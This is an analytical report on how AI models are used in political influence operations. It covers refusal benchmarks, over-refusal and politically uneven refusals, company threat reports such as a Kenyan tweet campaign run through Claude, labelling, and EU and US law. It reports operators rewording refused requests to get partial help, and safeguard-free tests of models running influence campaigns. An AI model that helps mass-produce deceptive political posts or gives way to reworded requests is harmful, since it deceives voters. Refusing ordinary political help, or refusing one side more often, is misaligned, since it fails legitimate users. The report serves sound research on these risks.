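A company can see the requests its model refuses and investigate the account, so it doesn't need to help operators in order to watch them. If OpenAI had helped for that reason, it would have been helping the police harass dissidents. The company still has to decide when to ban the account. Waiting gives investigators more evidence, but it also lets the operator keep getting help with less obvious tasks.

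A provincial police force can easily run its own models. A person working alone may find it harder, although Musser's cost estimates suggest that switching adds only a few cents to each post. Some operators don't switch. Several, including the builder of the Malaysian platform, reworded refused requests and got part of what they wanted.

Refusals still have some value because they take away the most convenient tool and can stop people who have little money or determination. They are least effective against governments, which have plenty of both.

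### Do models refuse election disinformation?

Williams and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 (released in April 2024), on 2,200 prompts they wrote for an imaginary disinformation campaign in Britain. Half concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half concerned claims about members of Parliament, such as an arrest for drug possession. The prompts asked for news articles, account biographies, tweets and replies, and used no tricks to get around refusals.

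Most models complied. On average, the 13 models openly refused 12.4% of the prompts in the half about politicians and 6.8% in the half about voting. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% in either half. Some of the oldest models also failed to help because their answers were incoherent.

These models are now old, and the test was partly unfair. In each half, 100 of the 1,100 prompts asked only for the biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town. Others asked for a tweet complaining that a politician had approved a nuclear power station. A model given only one such prompt has no good reason to refuse it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks harmless on its own, and companies have the same problem when they assess single requests.

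Operators could use Llama 3 instead of the models that refused, since it rarely refused and anyone could download it. In the study's experiment with 2,340 people, participants labelled Llama 3's texts as human-written 62% of the time, the highest share for any model.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing Claude models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The scores were lower in simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step methods of influence operations, at 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are more informative because the longer conversations are closer to how operators work. Even a low failure rate could help an operator who can start again after each refusal and needs only a few successes.

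How a model handles harmful requests also depends on where people use it. Anthropic found that safety instructions on its own website made Claude Opus 5 handle these requests better than it did through the API without them. The API is the connection that customers' programs use, and the Bangladeshi program used it too.

Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, the models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic concluded that they would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which contains hugobowne's notes on the test, reports that the weak points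 included managing networks of personas and coordinating when to deliver content.

Anthropic has since changed the test, so the results from July and September 2026 don't show whether newer models have improved. Outside tests of current models, like the one by Williams and colleagues, would be more convincing because Anthropic is testing its own products.

### When models refuse too much

A model that refused every question about politics would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests, but it would be no help to a student trying to understand a voting system, a charity translating a voter registration guide, or a candidate who can't afford a speechwriter.

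Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, because legitimate requests far outnumber those from influence operations.

Williams and colleagues tested whether models also refuse harmless requests, using 50 questions about policies and election details. Llama 2 and Gemma, which refused many malicious prompts, also refused some of these questions. The researchers conclude that models that refuse malicious prompts generally refuse harmless ones too. Gemini 1.0 Pro was an exception, refusing many of the malicious prompts but none of the harmless questions. All 50 questions asked for information, so the test didn't measure whether the models would help write a leaflet or a speech.

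The refusals were also politically uneven. The three models that refused most often were much more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse prompts about Labour politicians than about Conservatives, and about women than about men. These differences, which an average refusal rate would not show, put right-wing users at a disadvantage and give Conservative men the least protection from disinformation.

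Anthropic runs a separate test of whether Claude gives opposing political views equal depth and engagement. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The test should reveal a model that argues at length for one side and gives the other a single sentence, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model refuses one side more often.

Companies also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. Anthropic treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request and lowers a model's score for refusing it. OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for planning, translation, internal briefings and everyday writing, but not for mass messages. If a volunteer asks for 50 versions of an openly signed message to voters, a refusal would be correct under OpenAI's rules and probably a mistake under Anthropic's.

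Sometimes a company can change the output instead of refusing. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of election interference, OpenAI now has it produce a cartoon-like illustration rather than a realistic image. Satirists can still make their point, and viewers are less likely to mistake the picture for evidence. This is harder to do with text, because a post from a fake resident looks just like a post from a real one.

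### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the list.

The new version tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, and researchers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must be new, meaning nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. And the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

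OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails. Persuasion might meet the newness criterion, since one person in rural Bangladesh can now produce what once required a staff. The most obvious obstacle is severity. A manipulated election could do enormous damage, but it would be very hard to show that an operation had changed the result, let alone put a dollar figure on the damage.

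OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

Critics thought this was a step backwards. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that persuasion wasn't even on the new list of risks that OpenAI would study further. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the decision seemed reasonable, because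 persuasion is vaguer than the other risks and hard to test before release.

Etzioni was right about the trend, as models have since out-persuaded champion debaters. But a lack of persuasive text seldom limits an operation, and pre-release tests can't measure whether an operator will find readers. OpenAI therefore had a good case for relying on investigations, though not for leaving persuasion off its research list.

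In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

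Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this kind of monitoring. They have to do any testing before release, and the model's refusals may not last, since anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to comply.

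## What AI companies and platforms disclose, and what the law requires

Most of what the public knows about how influence operators use ChatGPT and Claude comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company decides what to publish. Social media platforms have reported on influence operations for longer. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published its first report in 2017.

### Who publishes, and how often

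Meta still publishes regular reports, but less often. A list by Meta (2026) has a report for nearly every month of 2020 and 2021, then one a quarter until May 2025. That August, Meta (2025) announced a change of format, and the next report came out in December. Meta now publishes two a year. The first for 2026 appeared on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the second on 27 August, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). Despite its title, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mainly covers the first half of the year.

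Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then did not publish another until September 2026. That report includes operations Anthropic had stopped as early as December 2025, so investigators at other companies may have waited nine months for the details, unless Anthropic had shared them privately. OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
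|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports in 2026 | At least five, from February to October | September | March and August |
| What it counts | Seldom the number of banned accounts, but it rates spread on the Breakout Scale | Some accounts and their output, with a Breakout Scale rating | Removed accounts, Pages and groups, their followers, and money spent on ads |
| Indicators | Mostly screenshots and a few named sites or pages | Lists of domains and accounts, some of them samples | A public list on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data |
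| Who was behind it | Usually a country, with "likely" or "very likely" | Often a named organisation, sometimes with a level of confidence | A named organisation or "links to" people in a country |

The other four large companies published less detail or did so less regularly, at least up to 2025. Google's quarterly bulletin listed the YouTube channels it had closed, usually with one sentence on the country and the subject. TikTok gave the number of accounts and followers in each network, where it operated from and whom it targeted. Microsoft's analysts wrote longer reports, mostly around elections, and often gave the groups code names. Twitter used to release the posts of operations it had removed, so outsiders could test its conclusions, but X no longer does.

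The AI developers xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek do not appear to have published a comparable series of threat reports by the end of 2025. All three have released open-weight models, whose use they can't monitor, but they also run chatbots themselves and could report on the misuse they see there.

The companies' attributions are hard to compare. When OpenAI wrote in June that the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts "likely originated in China", it was judging where the users were, and could not establish which institution they worked for. Anthropic has used "low confidence" for a narrower question, whether a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria worked for Chinese state security as a contractor or as an officer. Meta usually writes that its investigation "revealed links to" people in some country, without saying how strong the links are or whether the government knew.

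### A tip about Kenya

Operators can move from one company's model to another's in minutes, so the companies share leads. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after apparently losing access. Anthropic then looked for suspicious accounts in Kenya and found a single operator using Claude to mass-produce political tweets.

The operator supplied a topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts, with a character count for each post. Often the operator had already drafted all 50 and only wanted Claude to make them sound more human. In several sessions, Claude also built a small tool with a button to copy the whole batch.

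Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 general election and attacked two of the government's opponents, Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta. The instructions were to make the posts look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people.

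The same person also used the template to promote shops, under the marketing names "Shanki" and "Elkins Marketer". One promotion became a set of apparently unprompted tweets, with a link in every fifth tweet. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers for this sort of work, so the political work may also have been a paid job.

Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. It considers it plausible that the campaign was aligned with the ruling coalition, but it doesn't know who ran it or paid for it. Anthropic also writes that it removed "the organization behind" the account, which probably means a customer's workspace on Claude, since it had not identified any political organisation.

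It put the campaign in Category One and concluded that the posts had failed to reach or influence any real people. The rating fits what Anthropic found, but the conclusion is too strong. The network seems to have included local influencers with followers as well as fake accounts, and an AI company can't see who read the influencers' posts.

### Leads in both directions

OpenAI's "No Bell" investigation began with a lead from Meta, and in the Burke Institute case OpenAI sent information to Meta. After reviewing it, Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Meta also found activity that OpenAI had not reported. The operators had created fake personas on Instagram who posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, with AI-generated photographs and videos of them speaking to the camera. They had also posted fabricated papers by fictitious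 authors on genuine sites that host academic research.

Meta could also see that the operators had spent about $6,400 on ads, paid partly in Guatemalan quetzales. Their Pages had about 200 followers and their Instagram accounts another 200, so they spent at least $16 per follower. That is a poor return, though the figure overstates the failure because ads can also reach people who never follow the accounts.

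Meta linked the network to people in Russia, as OpenAI had. Meta's finding strengthens the attribution because Meta has its own evidence, such as payments and logins. But the finding isn't fully independent, since Meta knew what OpenAI suspected before it started investigating.

The companies use the same channels to combat other crimes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

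The public can use published indicators much as they would a private tip. If a company publishes a domain, a researcher can look up its registration date, find other sites on the same server and look for accounts that shared its links. The "shared deployment identifier" Anthropic published for LKM's fake newsrooms is especially useful because it ties about 70 sites to one customer. Screenshots are much less useful, particularly after the platform has deleted the posts.

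A mistaken tip could also spread from one company to the next. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten pieces of content it removed had not broken its rules. Its August chapter on influence operations gives no error rate for whole networks. The rate is probably lower because investigators examine networks more carefully than automated filters examine posts, but nobody outside Meta can verify this.

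### Why the companies publish, and what outsiders can't check

Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services, and hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns. Meta wants to inform governments and researchers and to "impose accountability" on operators by exposing them. Exposure seems to hinder operators, who have to replace their accounts and websites, but Meta concedes that disruption rarely ends a campaign. Doppelganger, a Russian operation Meta first exposed in 2022, stopped its daily activity for over a month in early 2026 and came back in March with ads against the Hungarian opposition.

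Outsiders can check some of the findings. Antoniuk points out that OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had published articles by invented Iranian journalists, but other reporters identified some of them. But nobody outside the company can check the prompts, which are often the main evidence of what an operator intended. In 2019, Camille François complained that platforms' enforcement was opaque. Her complaint applies even more to AI companies, because a platform's evidence includes public posts. A company could let an outside reviewer read the conversations in a sample of cases under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer might also catch contradictions, such as Anthropic's two accounts of whether anyone delivered the ghost-written testimony at the UN.

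The choice of cases can mislead even if every case is accurate. Since 2017, Meta has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These counts don't measure how much propaganda each country produces, because a network of four accounts counts as much as one of a thousand, and the total depends on whether investigators treat related campaigns as one operation or several. The total also depends on which platforms operators use. Meta's August report describes no networks from China, while OpenAI's June report covers only networks from China.

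The companies also expose operations that come from or support US partners. Meta's nine shorter case studies include a network that supported Ukraine's military and raised fears of Russian influence. Another case study covers an Israeli influence-for-hire operation with 1,044 Instagram accounts, which ran anti-Muslim campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. However, neither Meta's case studies nor Anthropic's nine influence cases include an operation that the company traced to the United States. The reports don't show why. American operators may be using other tools or hiding better, or the companies may be looking elsewhere.

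Selection bias also weakens Meta's most reassuring conclusion, that its detection methods remain effective against operations that use AI. Every network it described had used generative AI, and Meta had identified them through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. This shows that the methods catch some of these operations, but the report could not include networks that evaded detection, so it can't show how many do.

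In the same report, Meta said it had removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets in a joint action against scammers, which contributed to 63 arrests. But on 3 December, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Both can be true, because Meta was counting what it had caught. This case concerns fraud, not influence operations, but the same caution applies to the numbers in any threat report.

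### Free publicity for a failed campaign

Hardly anyone saw the Chinese posts about data centres and electricity bills until OpenAI wrote about them. SlashGear ran the headline "OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers". OpenAI had not claimed this, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that the operators were powerful, and perhaps that neighbours who complained about their bills had been fooled by the Chinese posts.

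OpenAI also had an interest in the subject it was investigating. It needs data centres, and in its June report it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. The other campaign in the report was connected to accounts that had attacked OpenAI by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

The evidence for that connection is moderately good. Accounts that had made the false claim about user data amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts repeatedly, and on one occasion accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them without being asked. But none of the accounts that made the false claim had posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to rely on the same public evidence as anyone else.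 OpenAI called the connection likely, which seems fair.

OpenAI's explanation of the motive is more speculative. It compared the attacks on itself with Chinese campaigns in 2022 against Western rare-earth mining companies, and noted that both industries were priorities in China's five-year plans. This is consistent with its explanation, but it is weak evidence because the plans cover many industries.

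Staying silent would also have had drawbacks, because other investigators would not have known what to look for and critics could have accused OpenAI of hiding attacks on its own industry. A company in this position does best to publish the accounts and domains, state the operation's reach in the first sentence, and leave out praise of its own products.

### Labels, provenance and location

Threat reports reach specialists and journalists. Labels are supposed to help the person who is looking at a post.

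One approach is for the AI company to attach provenance data to each generated image. This is a digitally signed record of which tool made the image, often in a format from an industry group called C2PA. A platform can read the record and display a label, but taking a screenshot loses the record, as does copying text out of a chatbot. A statistical watermark in the words survives copying but not translation. Operators can also use a model that adds neither a record nor a watermark.

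Experiments have found different effects when readers see a label. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi had almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rate news headlines. The label "AI-generated" made people less inclined to believe and share a headline, even when the headline was true or written by a person. Labelling a headline false had an effect about three times as large.

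In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote the arguments, others were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were or how willing people were to share them.

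The difference probably arises because readers have to take a headline on trust but can judge an argument's reasons for themselves. This fits the election experiments, in which people changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot meant to persuade them. A label would therefore weaken the effect of an invented news story more than that of a well-argued post.

An AI label also doesn't reveal the main deception. If the posts from the construction company's hundred fake residents were all labeled, readers would know that a machine had written them, but not that the company was behind them. Plenty of real residents use chatbots to tidy up their writing, so the label wouldn't show that these residents were fake. And the Internet Research Agency's staff, who typed everything themselves, would have needed no label.

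Notices about an account's location address the deception more directly. Facebook shows where the managers of some Pages are, so anyone could see that "Argentinian" news pages had managers in Pakistan and Armenia. Some of the "No Bell" pages about Africa had managers in Russia and Ukraine. X began showing each account's country in November 2025, and users soon found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but were apparently based abroad. X admitted that some of the locations were wrong.

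Careful operators can also fake their location. Meta removed an Iranian network of 35 accounts, which about 79,400 accounts followed on Instagram. Its operators claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta and connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses, so a location notice based on those addresses would have supported their false claims. A foreign location doesn't prove deception either, since emigrants and travellers also post about politics at home.

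### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this labelling. Companies that provide AI systems must let people know when they are talking to one, unless it is obvious. Those whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI, and so must anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

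The rule on text has a large exception, which waives disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to draft its football results. But the Iranian articles and Dr Godsin's also went to outlets with editors, so the exception could cover some of the most successful material in recent operations. An operator in St Petersburg is unlikely to comply with the other requirements in this article of the law anyway. The duty to mark output is more promising, because it falls on the AI company and doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

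The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, so their deadline also depends on the amending law.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts, and to take steps to reduce the risk. They don't have to publish case studies of the operations they find. These duties apply to a chatbot company only if the European Commission designates its service as a very large platform or search engine.

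The same law could let outsiders check what companies tell them. Researchers who study systemic risks can ask for access to public data, and since 29 October 2025 those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. With this data, they could test a platform's claim that a network reached almost nobody, or look for networks the platform had missed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

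The Commission is still bringing cases a year later. Besides the case over Meta's scam ads, it has issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, according to a *Disinfo Update* (2026) from EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, the *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 4 November described the Commission's enforcement of the law as understaffed, and the scam ads investigation took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding.

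### American state law

The United States has no federal equivalent of these rules, and state laws cover only parts of the problem. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An account counts as a bot only if practically all its posts happen without a person. The company would probably be breaking this law if AI agents ran the hundred fake residents' accounts before a referendum on the bridge. The law would not apply if the company's staff pasted in posts from a chatbot, as the Kenyan operator seems to have intended, or if the town council was making the decision without an election.

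California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to put hidden provenance marks in the images, video and audio their systems make and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Legislators postponed the law's start to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, which must start showing provenance data to users in January 2027. The law doesn't cover text, which most influence operations rely on.

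State laws that directly regulate political content face challenges under the constitutional protection of free speech and the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one on free speech grounds and the other under the liability shield. Laws about hidden sponsors or automated accounts are easier to defend because courts don't have to decide which political claims are true.

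### The federal units that closed in 2025

Until 2025, several American agencies had staff who tracked foreign influence operations and could warn companies about them. The new administration closed most of these units within eight months.

| Unit | What happened | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February | To free resources for more pressing priorities and prevent abuses of prosecutorial power |
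| Election disinformation work at CISA, the cybersecurity agency | The agency put staff on leave in February | CISA should concentrate on protecting infrastructure and not police speech |
| State Department's office against foreign information manipulation, formerly the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | It had spent millions to silence and censor Americans |
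| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that she would shut it and move its core work elsewhere | It duplicated other offices, and the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

The complaint about censorship had some basis in how the units worked, though "censor" is a strong word. The Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rated American news sites for advertisers. Conservative outlets complained that the index's low ratings cost them income. A government that funds such a group is at least close to taking sides in a domestic argument.

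Critics thought the closures went much further than that problem required. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, called closing its successor a form of unilateral disarmament against Russia and China. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab objected to Gabbard's claim that the Foreign Malign Influence Center duplicated other work, because Congress had created it to coordinate agencies whose findings sometimes conflicted.

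Companies can still investigate without these units, as their 2026 reports show. But governments can get evidence that companies can't, through search warrants, seized servers and intelligence from abroad. In August 2026, Meta explained why it connects the Russian organisation ANO Dialog with Doppelganger. It cited its own observations, including that both had hired the same contractor. It also cited the US Department of Justice, which, before the closures, had attributed some of Doppelganger's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog.
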